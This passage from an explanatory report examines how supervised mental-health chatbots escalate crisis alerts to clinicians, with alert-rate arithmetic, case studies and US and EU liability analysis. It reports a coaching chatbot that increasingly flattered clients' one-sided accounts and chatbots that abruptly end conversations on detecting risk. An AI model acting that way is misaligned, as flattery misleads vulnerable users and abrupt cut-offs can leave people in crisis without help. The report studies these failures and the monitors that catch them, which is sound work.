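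A second detector can help if it misses different messages from the first. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that no clinician supervises. Ash's separate risk classifier missed 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but in 77 of them the chatbot itself gave the user crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and when the user later wrote in it, the chatbot recognised the code but the classifier did not. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. The result is also limited to helpline numbers, which users must call themselves, whereas a supervised service should bring a clinician to the patient.

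Staffing can also determine the threshold for review. In the Ash audit, a language model read each conversation four times. At first, psychologists reviewed every conversation that the model flagged at least once but the classifier missed. They later reviewed only those with three or four flags, because they couldn't keep up with the false alarms. The change was probably harmless here, since none of the 318 conversations flagged once or twice in the first batch lacked crisis resources. Without such a check, a clinic that raised its threshold would not know whether its clinicians were missing patients who needed help.

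Clinicians seem to prefer too many alarms to too few. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% and 48.1% for two automated checks on mental health chatbots. The clinicians involved kept a default that treats uncertain cases as unsafe, even after the team had shown them its drawbacks. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a detector that finds 92% of crises, gives the usual reason: someone may die if a crisis is missed, whereas a false alarm only requires a second look. That is plainly right for a single message, but with thousands of messages, the second looks take up time that a clinician needs for the real emergencies.

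### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people use a programme in a given week and 50 of them are at acute risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of them and misses five. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,950 people who are not at acute risk, or about 498. Only about one alert in 12 is for someone at acute risk. At ten minutes per alert, clinicians would need about 90 hours to review them all.

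| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts | False alarms | Real alerts as a share of all alerts | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 45 | 498 | 1 in 12 | 90 |
| 98% | 85% | 49 | 1,493 | 1 in 31 | 257 |
| 90% | 99% | 45 | 100 | 1 in 3 | 24 |

In the second row, a lower threshold might find four more people but take 167 extra hours. That may be worthwhile if the clinic has the staff. If it doesn't, all 49 people wait longer. A better detector, as in the third row, saves more time than any change of threshold.

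Ninety hours is just over half of the 168 hours in a week, so one clinician on duty at all times could in principle handle the alerts. But they won't arrive evenly. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of the chatbot Therabot rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. If alerts arrived at twice the average rate, each hour would bring about 65 minutes of work, and the queue would grow until the rush ended. The clinic should therefore handle the most alarming messages first.

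A small clinic with 400 patients and the same rates would get about 22 alerts a week, which is less than four hours' work. It would still need someone awake for all 168 hours of the week, and that takes more than four full-time clinicians. Several clinics could share an on-call team, though its members would not know the patients.

Real services vary widely. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot at the mental health company Spring Health, in which the detector was set to be very sensitive. Ten of 125 participants triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed every alert within two hours and found nobody who needed a call, which is unsurprising because the pilot had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. Cerebral's alerts were right far more often, but it counted an alert as right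 if the message deserved a specialist's attention, which included messages such as "I'm so depressed". The share of its alerts that concerned acute danger must have been smaller.

### Getting somebody to read the alert

Cerebral's software checked for new messages every ten minutes and posted the worrying ones to a channel that a crisis team watched. On a typical day in October 2022, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's assessment was between 8 and 13 minutes, and the specialist accounted for no more than about one of those minutes. Before the system was introduced, replies to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates the improvement, which is still very large, because a few very late replies can raise an average but hardly affect a median. The measurement also ended when the specialist labelled the message, possibly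 well before anyone spoke to the patient, and a daily median can hide slow nights.

Cerebral's specialists were waiting for alerts, but a therapist may be with another patient or asleep. Even a clinician who is already looking at the patient's record can overlook a warning. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing clinicians a warning that a statistical model had predicted a raised risk of suicide, in 596 patient visits to neurology clinics in Tennessee. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits when the warning popped up on the screen, and in 4% when it appeared only in a side panel.

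An alert has to interrupt somebody, but the clinic can't assume that the clinician will act on it. The programme should require her to confirm that she has taken the case, and pass the alert to a deputy if she doesn't. If an alert goes unread all night, the on-call clinician may be at fault for ignoring her phone. The clinic is at fault if it named no deputy or sent her more false alarms than anyone could keep up with. The programme shouldn't tell the patient that help is on its way until a human has accepted the alert.

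### Reaching the patient and recording the outcome

Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, report on a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. Eleven of the 80 participants triggered 12 alerts. Clinicians telephoned them, reached all but one within hours, and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk.

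The remaining participant didn't answer calls or emails but kept using the app. Participants had named an emergency contact at the start, but the team decided that this case did not meet its criteria for calling one. The team eventually withdrew the participant from the trial and emailed them a list of services. The decision not to call the contact seems defensible, since the team could see that the person was still using the app, but a clinic has to settle such criteria before it needs them.

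Clinicians in the trial had 24 hours to call after an alert, and alerts came from a weekly questionnaire, so someone could become suicidal days before the next questionnaire. This delay was tolerable for participants who had no active suicidal thoughts in the month before the trial. A call within 24 hours would also have been soon enough in the missed-warning case, but nobody could have known that on Tuesday night.

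The losses at each step compound. Suppose the detector flags 45 of the 50 people at risk, staff read nine in ten of those alerts in time, and they reach nine in ten of the patients they call. About 36 people get help. A perfect detector would raise this to about 40, while reading every alert in time and reaching every patient called would raise it to 45. So a clinic that blames the developer for every missed patient may be overlooking its own larger share of the losses.

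Recording the response to an alert is the easiest step to skip. In the neurology trial, pop-ups led clinicians to decide on an assessment in 121 visits, but they documented one in only 63. In the other 58, the assessment may have been done but not recorded, or not done at all. Cerebral's specialists pressed a button to say whether each alert was appropriate, which helps the developer improve the detector but doesn't record what happened to the patient.

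### Reading every reply in the Therabot trial

A detector that reads only the patient's messages will miss dangerous errors in the chatbot's own replies. The Therabot trial is the best-known example of staff checking everything. It recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it also showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

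Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for instance after it gave medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in all, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. That is about one intervention for every four people who had access. Staff in an ordinary clinic might need to intervene more often, because the trial excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis.

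Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list, but all the users had this monitoring, so the trial can't show how much the monitoring contributed to their safety. Heinz told Dartmouth that the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away".

Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, doubt that a service could review every interaction by hand outside a trial. Reviewing 27,000 replies at 15 seconds each takes about 115 hours. If 10,000 people used a programme as much as the trial's participants did, staff would need about 1,350 hours a week to review all the replies, compared with 90 hours for the alerts in the example above.

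### Reading a selection of 350,000 coaching conversations

The company Grow Therapy chose to review a selection of conversations with its AI coach, which it offers for use between therapy sessions. Its network connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians in the United States. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

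The first layer of oversight is preventive design. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis. Before each release, the company tests the coach in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

The second layer is real-time monitoring, in which a separate language model checks each message while the coach prepares its reply. If the concern is mild, the system asks whether the client is safe and suggests support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the number of the national crisis line and notifies the client's therapist through an online portal. The therapist decides whether the client may use the coach again. If this happens at night, the therapist may not open the portal until morning,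 and until then the client has the crisis line number but cannot use the coach.

In the third layer, continuous evaluation, another language model scores every conversation, and psychologists and clinical social workers read a subset. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest. They found, for example, that the monitor was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services. The company adjusted the thresholds and says unnecessary interruptions fell without worsening the detection of real danger.

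Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the model had flagged as in the others. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing which conversations to review, but most of the poor conversations could still be unflagged. Suppose the model flags 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and 10 of those 50 (20%) are poor. If 5% of the other 950 are poor, the model has missed about 48, more than four-fifths of all the poor conversations.

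The company also reports that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations and more motivated in 64.9%. A language model made these judgements, and there was no comparison group. The study doesn't report how many safety alerts there were, how soon therapists read them or how many crises the monitor missed, so it can't show whether alerts reached clinicians in time.

The study argues that human review of every output is not feasible at the scale needed and may even be unsafe, because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. This is convincing for a clinician who would have to approve each reply, or for a central team reading strangers' conversations all day, but less so for therapists reading their own clients' conversations afterwards. More than half of the network's clinicians have a client who uses the coach, so the average is fewer than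 three conversations per clinician per month, or about a quarter of an hour of reading at five minutes each. Some therapists would have far more to read than others, and somebody would have to pay for their time. Reading the next day would not replace a night-time alert, but it might catch what the alert had missed. Therapists can already open the conversations, so the company could require this without building anything new.

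### Deterioration with no alarming message

Some patients get worse without ever writing a message that should trigger an alert. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They may sleep less, withdraw from other people and use the chatbot compulsively while the text of each exchange looks harmless. Most safety tests miss this decline because they score a single reply or a few turns, while the decline can take place over hundreds of exchanges.

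A patient might write at eleven at night in the first week, at one in the morning in the second and at four in the third, and mention her sister less each time. Only someone who compares the weeks could notice these changes. This is a task for the treating clinician more than for whoever is on call, and the clinic's weekly summary should help by showing changes in the patient's sleep, contact with other people and time spent on the programme.

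The chatbot can contribute to the decline. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that, as conversations went on, the coach increasingly agreed with clients' one-sided accounts of their relationships. The company reduced this flattery by giving the coach less of the earlier conversation to work from. A safety monitor with the same limit would be worse at noticing gradual change, so it probably needs to see more of the conversation than the coach does.

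Even a monitor that retains every message can analyse only the text. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. A programme could send an alert when a patient who usually writes a lot stops writing, but most people who stop using an app are busy or bored, so this would add many false alarms. A brief call from staff after two weeks without messages might be more sensible than an emergency alert.

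### When the safety response does harm

A system that correctly detects danger can still make matters worse by ending the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Someone who has just disclosed something painful gets a stock message and a telephone number, feels rejected, and may be less willing to ask for help again. Morrin compares ending the conversation this way to a psychotherapist walking out when a session becomes difficult.

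The evidence for this harm is thin. Ni and Yang rely on users' reports and on theories of attachment and therapy, and call their argument a hypothesis. Morrin cites research in which patients who left psychotherapy early did worse, but these patients may have been doing badly already. Morrin also cites research in which unplanned disconnections interrupted the work of crisis lines, but accepts that none of this research proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

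False alarms make it more important to reach a clinician in time. In the example with 10,000 users, a programme that stopped at every alert would cut off 11 people who were not at acute risk for each one who was. Telling everyone flagged to go to an emergency department would be worse. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite a consensus among suicide experts that on-screen messages should offer crisis numbers but should not send everyone with suicidal thoughts to hospital, because this is unwarranted for many and could harm some. A clinician should make that decision after talking to the person.

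Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover, in which the programme explains its limits before any crisis. During a crisis, it acknowledges the distress, explains which rule applies, offers a few safe choices and helps the person prepare to contact someone. This keeps a patient in danger talking to a machine that may say something harmful. In supervised care, the programme can limit this risk by alerting the clinician at once and continuing only a restricted conversation until she takes over. Ash already partly separates these two functions, because its classifier can display a crisis banner while the chatbot continues the conversation. No trial seems to have tested whether patients fare better with a gradual handover than with an abrupt stop.

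### The privacy cost of alerting others

Each alert lets someone read a message that the patient may have meant to keep private. In the example, clinicians would read the private messages of about 498 people a week who were not at acute risk, and the clinic might keep a suicide alert in each of their records. People who disclose more to a computer than to a human, as in the experiment Grohol cites, may disclose less once they learn that a stranger could read their messages, and the detector would then miss more of those at risk.

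Contacting a relative reveals more about the patient and can be dangerous. Cerebral's and Grow Therapy's systems both check for signs of domestic violence, and a call to the patient's home could alert a violent partner that she has asked for help. Patients should therefore choose their emergency contact in advance, say who must never be called, and be able to change these choices later.

Clinics can limit what each person sees. At Grow Therapy, only the client's therapist and designated quality reviewers can access conversations. An on-call clinician could start with the flagged message and the few before it, and open the rest only if necessary. A relative asked to check on the patient needs to know that the clinic is worried, but seldom what the patient wrote.

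These disclosures are easier to justify in supervised care because the patient already has a clinician and can agree to the arrangement at the start. It is unsettled whether general-purpose chatbots should escalate beyond offering crisis-line links. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* lists this among the questions that AI companies and mental health organisations discussed at a workshop.

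### What would show that escalation works

Hospital administrators and clinicians judge alerts by different standards. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians wanted it to change care and improve patients' outcomes. Most of the evidence on escalation in mental health care meets only the administrators' standard, and some meets neither. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) describes a therapist-supervised chatbot that flagged any mention of self-harm for immediate human follow-up, but nothing triggered an alert during the pilot, so it did not test the escalation to a human. Only two of the 21 chatbot studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed reported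 formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined an adverse event.

A clinic can cheaply test how quickly its clinicians respond by sending invented crisis messages at unannounced times, including 3 a.m. on a public holiday. It should report how long the slowest 5% of alerts waited, separately for nights and weekends, because the median gives little information about the longest waits. It should also report how many patients staff spoke to.

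Patients are safer if fewer of them attempt suicide, seriously harm themselves or die. To measure this, Morrin proposes asking patients for consent to link their conversations to their health records, with names removed and strict limits on access. The linked records must include patients who never triggered an alert, because otherwise reviewers could not find the cases the system missed. Reviewers could then read the conversations that preceded each suicide attempt and determine which of the six steps had failed.

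Researchers would also need a comparison. It would be wrong to withhold alerts from suicidal patients at random, but if a group of clinics could not all start a night-time on-call team at once, they could start in random order. Suicide attempts should be the main outcome, and because they are rare, the group would have to be large. Emergency department visits would be a poor substitute because they might fall as patients got help earlier or rise as clinicians reached more people who needed to go.

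## Who pays when a patient is harmed?

Suppose the man in the missed-warning case recovers and sues in an American court. State law governs most injury claims in the United States, so his chances depend partly on where he lives. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so his lawyer would have to reason mainly from cases about hospitals, drugs and ordinary software. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used an invented lawsuit to study people's judgements because there were too few real ones.

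### The claims against the psychiatrist and the clinic

To win a malpractice claim against the psychiatrist, he must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The duty is clear because he was her patient. To help the jury decide whether she breached it, expert witnesses would describe what a reasonably careful psychiatrist would have done, but they would probably disagree because there is no settled custom for supervising a chat programme. If the clinic had told her that the programme missed one warning in ten and she still accepted a weekly summary, his case would be much stronger.

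Causation may be harder to prove. The patient must show that proper supervision would more likely than not have prevented his suicide attempt. Reading his messages daily could have prevented it, but if a competent psychiatrist would have read them only on Mondays, his psychiatrist's failure to read them made no difference to the outcome.

*Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* describes a US claim against a clinic and a doctor who had relied on heart evaluation software's output about a possible inherited heart defect. The claim failed on causation because the court found no substantial evidence that the patient, who had died, would have acted differently if he had not gone to the clinic. A case that fails on causation gives doctors little guidance on how far they may rely on software.

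Under vicarious liability, the clinic has to pay for the psychiatrist's negligence if she is its employee, even if the clinic did nothing wrong. This rule usually doesn't extend to independent contractors, and a programme is neither an employee nor a contractor. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests that the law could treat an AI system as a subordinate, so that the clinician or the facility would be liable for its errors as they would for an assistant's. American courts don't appear to have adopted this idea for medical AI.

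He can also sue the clinic for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital for its own failings, and courts in many other states have since recognised similar duties. In 1991 Pennsylvania's highest court included safe and adequate equipment among these duties. The man would argue that the clinic bought the programme without asking how many warnings it missed and assigned nobody to read the conversations.

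This may be his best claim, although courts have developed these duties mainly for hospitals and have hardly applied them to AI. The evidence would be in the clinic's contracts, rotas and emails, and a jury could understand it without learning how a language model works.

### The claim against the developer

If the programme counts as a product, the man can sue the developer under strict product liability without having to prove carelessness. American courts developed this kind of liability for physical goods but have often treated software as a service or information. In a 2020 case about New Jersey law, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) describes the same doubt about "pure" software in other countries.

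A Florida case suggests courts may be changing their approach to chatbots. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose companion chatbot he had used heavily with no clinician involved. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

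Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but it would help the man because the alert threshold is part of the programme's design. The friendly reply congratulating him on getting organised looks more like expression, so the developer would probably argue that he can't sue over it.

He would still have to show a defect, and one missed warning may not be enough, since every detector misses some. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that a product claim is more promising when errors are systematic. If tests showed that the programme regularly mistook giving things away for tidying up, he could argue that it was defective for everyone who expressed suicidal intent in that way. The developer would have a much better defence if the programme recognised 99 of 100 such messages and missed his.

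The developer may also argue that it told the psychiatrist about the programme's limits and had no duty to tell the patient. This defence, the learned intermediary doctrine, comes from cases about prescription drugs. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) explains that the doctor knows the drug and the patient, and so is in the best position to pass on a warning that fits the person. The law firm thinks the doctrine could expand to cover doctors assisted by AI, and perhaps AI acting alone, but says the chain of communication becomes less clear when a system advises patients directly.

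*Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, the 1974 case the firm cites for the doctrine, also shows its limits. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, reasoning that because no doctor had weighed the risks for that child, the company should have made sure a warning reached her parents. The man could argue that no doctor stood between him and the programme on Tuesday night either, but the developer would reply that his psychiatrist had approved it for him. No court has yet settled this question for an AI system that talks to patients under a clinician's supervision.

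Much of the literature divides liability by how independently a system works. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a 2023 review, reports a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable if people used it properly and for its approved purpose. The clinician would remain liable when using an assistive system, whose output they can evaluate independently. The review found no consensus on who should be liable.

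The programme in the missed-warning case is not clearly assistive or autonomous. It replied and withheld the alert on its own, but the developer sold it for use under supervision. In court, the developer would call it assistive and the psychiatrist would call it autonomous. The psychiatrist has the better argument about Tuesday's reply, because she had no chance to evaluate it.

### The patient's own fault

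All the defendants could argue that the man was partly at fault for not pressing the button to reach a human. In most states, a jury that agreed would reduce his damages in proportion to his share of the fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, even a small share can defeat a negligence claim.

Courts have dealt with similar arguments in cases about suicidal patients. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a hospital patient who had jumped from a window after an overdose. It refused to let the staff blame her for harming herself, because their duty of care included preventing self-harm. The man could argue that detecting suicide risk was one of the programme's purposes. But his clinic had much less control over him than a hospital has over an inpatient, and other states may not follow New Jersey. Courts don't seem to have decided whether failing to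 press an escalation button counts as fault.

Suppose a jury values a patient's injuries at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the clinic, 10% to the psychiatrist and 10% to the patient. In most states he would be entitled to $900,000. If the developer was bankrupt and each defendant had to pay only its own share, he would receive $400,000. But in states that make defendants jointly liable, he could collect the full $900,000 from the clinic, which would then have to try to recover the developer's share.

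### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers settle them partly by predicting what a jury would do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults in March 2020 about a fictional doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant read one version of the story, and in every version the doctor's decision harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

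Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings after exclusions, and higher numbers mean less blame.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
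|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted AI advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave a nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All four groups judged doctors most harshly when they rejected AI advice to give the standard dose. These doctors had departed from both ordinary practice and the AI's advice. Legal scholars had expected standard care to protect doctors who rejected unusual AI advice, but participants judged these doctors about the same as those who accepted it, or slightly more harshly in the 2020 study.

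Tobia and colleagues predicted that any legal incentive to follow AI would grow stronger as AI use spread. The replication does not support this. Among American adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so the comparison is rough, and AI use has spread much further since 2023.

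Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

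Information about the AI's error rate made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. Of those who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, and who also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Developers that publish their error rates may therefore help clinicians in court, though the same figures could hurt a clinic that knew them and did nothing.

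In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI flagged the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed. Of 142 participants, 106 (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result on display, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result may therefore give a clinician some legal protection as well as some protection against automation bias. Nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

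The missed-warning case most resembles the version in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding. But the radiologist had the scan in front of them, while the psychiatrist never saw the message. Jurors might excuse her for that, or they might blame her for not looking. The experiments can't show which, because in all of them the doctor made the decision. Participants also judged only the doctor, while a real jury could often assign part of the fault to a hospital or developer.

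### How European law would treat the same claim

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether the developer sells it on a disc or runs it online, so the man would not have to argue that point there. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

Madeira and colleagues explain that the directive makes a claim easier to prove. Once the man has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as the message and the programme's reply, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is proportionate. The court can presume that the programme was defective if the developer refuses, or in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the man establishes a defect that typically causes his kind of injury, the court can presume that it caused his.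 The developer can rebut these presumptions, and the man must still prove that he suffered damage.

Disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where people who sue can already demand many of the other side's internal documents. The presumptions would help patients in either place, because a patient may receive thousands of pages of test results and still be unable to show why the programme misread one message.

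The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A major update can bring an older programme under the new directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market. For chat programmes that change every few months, lawyers may argue about which update was large enough to bring the new rules into force.

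Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Patients' rights may therefore differ between neighbouring countries for some time. In October 2026, Madeira and colleagues still listed the directive's implementation among the developments that could change the legal position.

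The directive also leaves out much of what may have gone wrong in the missed-warning case. If the programme worked as well as anyone could expect and the clinic used it badly, the man would have no defect to sue over and would depend on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims like this. According to *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, it would have given victims a right to information about AI systems and a presumption of causality. If the clinic had breached a relevant duty, a court could have presumed in some circumstances that the breach led to the programme's failure. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement.

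### Three models of liability and their incentives

The three alternatives to layered accountability, which Madeira and colleagues adapt from Bottomley and Thaldar, are the reliance, deviance and neutrality models. They differ in what they encourage people to do before anyone is harmed. Suppose a programme's missed warnings cause $1 million of harm a year, and the developer could halve this by spending $200,000 on better detection. Patients would be better off if it spent the money.

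The deviance model leaves the clinician fully liable, so the developer saves nothing by spending the $200,000 unless clinics would otherwise refuse to buy the programme. Clinicians have a strong reason to check the programme's output, but they may also practise defensively or avoid useful tools. In psychiatry, defensive practice can mean hospitalising someone who doesn't need it.

The reliance model partly protects a clinician who reasonably relies on a validated system, but it also gives her less reason to question that system. The effect on the developer depends on a separate rule about whether patients can successfully sue it. If they can, spending $200,000 saves the developer $500,000 a year. If they can't, patients bear the loss, and neither the clinician nor the developer has much reason to prevent it.

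The neutrality model pays injured patients from insurance or a collective fund without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand has long compensated people injured by medical treatment this way. The man could receive money without having to prove who should have read his message.

Madeira and colleagues say a no-fault system would also need audits, enforcement and a way to recover money from developers or care organisations, so that developers stay careful. This combination looks better for patients than any of the three models alone. The fund could pay the man first and then pursue the developer, with engineers and lawyers he could never afford. It would still have to decide which injuries the AI had caused, which is difficult when a patient was already ill.

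### Contracts and Doctronic's terms

A contract can shift a loss from one party to another before any court considers who was at fault. If the clinic had agreed to cover the developer's losses from lawsuits, it could have to pay most of the bill even if a court found the developer half at fault. Patients also agree to contracts, usually by clicking a button.

According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 that Doctronic's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that its service creates a physician-patient relationship. In the version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* online on 22 November 2026, that denial applies only to the company's free AI tool. Under those terms, a patient who uses the Utah prescription service has a physician-patient relationship with the physician named on the renewal.

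The company's terms have changed. In the March 2024 version, Doctronic (2024) ruled out any such relationship and warned users that "Doctronic is often wrong". A version from late June 2026 already had separate provisions for Doctronic's free tool and its Utah service. Jaiswal and colleagues may have relied on an earlier version or on the terms for the free tool.

The new wording helps patients, who now have a named physician with a duty of care, but it is worse for the physician. Each renewal counts as the practice of medicine by the physician of record, even if she did not review it. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians merely for lending their names, but a patient could use the terms as evidence that the physician owed a duty and was responsible for a renewal she never saw. The contract comes close to making her a liability sink, although the company or its insurer may pay in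 practice.

The cap on damages also depends on the service. For the free tool, it is $200 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is more. For Utah renewals, the company's total liability can't exceed the limits of the relevant insurance. The terms don't give those limits, so patients can't tell how much protection they have.

Both services are covered by arbitration terms, under which patients give up a jury trial and can't join a class action, though they can still take small claims to court. They can opt out of arbitration by post, but only within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. A patient who receives a 90-day supply of a blood thinner and has a serious bleed in the second month has already missed that deadline. Arbitration hearings are usually private, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts, so a patient's win may not make the law any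 clearer.

The terms also require users to cover the company's losses from the users' misuse or negligence. Utah patients are exempt unless they knowingly gave false or seriously incomplete information or materially breached the terms. This is a reasonable limit because it spares patients who simply forgot something.

The rules for the free tool are much less suitable as a model for mental health care. They forbid anyone with current or past suicidal thoughts, or a history of psychiatric problems, from using it. If the clinic in the missed-warning case had copied these rules, the man would have broken them by using the programme, even though it was meant for patients like him.

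Courts may refuse to enforce some contract terms that limit liability. In 1963, California's Supreme Court rejected a release in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for future negligence, partly because sick people have little power to bargain. Doctronic's terms make an exception for liability that the law doesn't allow companies to limit. The EU's revised directive sets a clearer rule that a company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under the directive.

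### What insurance covers

Insurers usually pay malpractice damages, so when a court divides fault, it often determines how much each insurer pays. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that Utah's pilot includes malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions. The law firm thinks this could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility, but it still advises clinicians to assess their own liability risk.

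An ordinary malpractice policy may not cover harm from an AI reply that nobody reviewed. It covers the professional services of the people and organisations it names, and an insurer could argue that the reply was not a clinician's service. General business insurance may not cover the harm either, because it often excludes professional services. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, one of which removes cover for bodily injury. Each insurer decides whether to use these exclusions, so two clinics with the same chat programme could have very different protection.

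Some insurers sell policies for AI. Armilla, which offers cover through Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before insuring it and pays certain losses if the system's performance later deteriorates. An insurer like this could require tests that a small clinic can't run itself, and charge more for a system that misses more warnings. But to price the risk well, it would need developers to report their failures honestly.

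A single fault in an AI system can also injure many patients at once, a problem that rarely arises with insurance for individual doctors. A common American malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. Suppose a faulty update caused 30 patients losses of $500,000 each, or $15 million in total. A policy with those limits would pay them an average of $100,000 each. If the company's terms capped its liability at the policy's limits, the patients could not recover the remaining $12 million from the company.

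### Rulings and rules that would settle who pays

Court rulings could answer several open questions. An appeals court could decide whether software that assesses a patient's risk is a product, and whether warning the supervising clinician is enough when the software talks directly to the patient. Another could decide whether a psychiatrist may reasonably supervise through weekly summaries, but that ruling would have limited reach because the answer depends on how ill the patients are and how often the programme fails. In Europe, the Court of Justice will probably have to explain how many warnings a detector can miss before it counts as defective.

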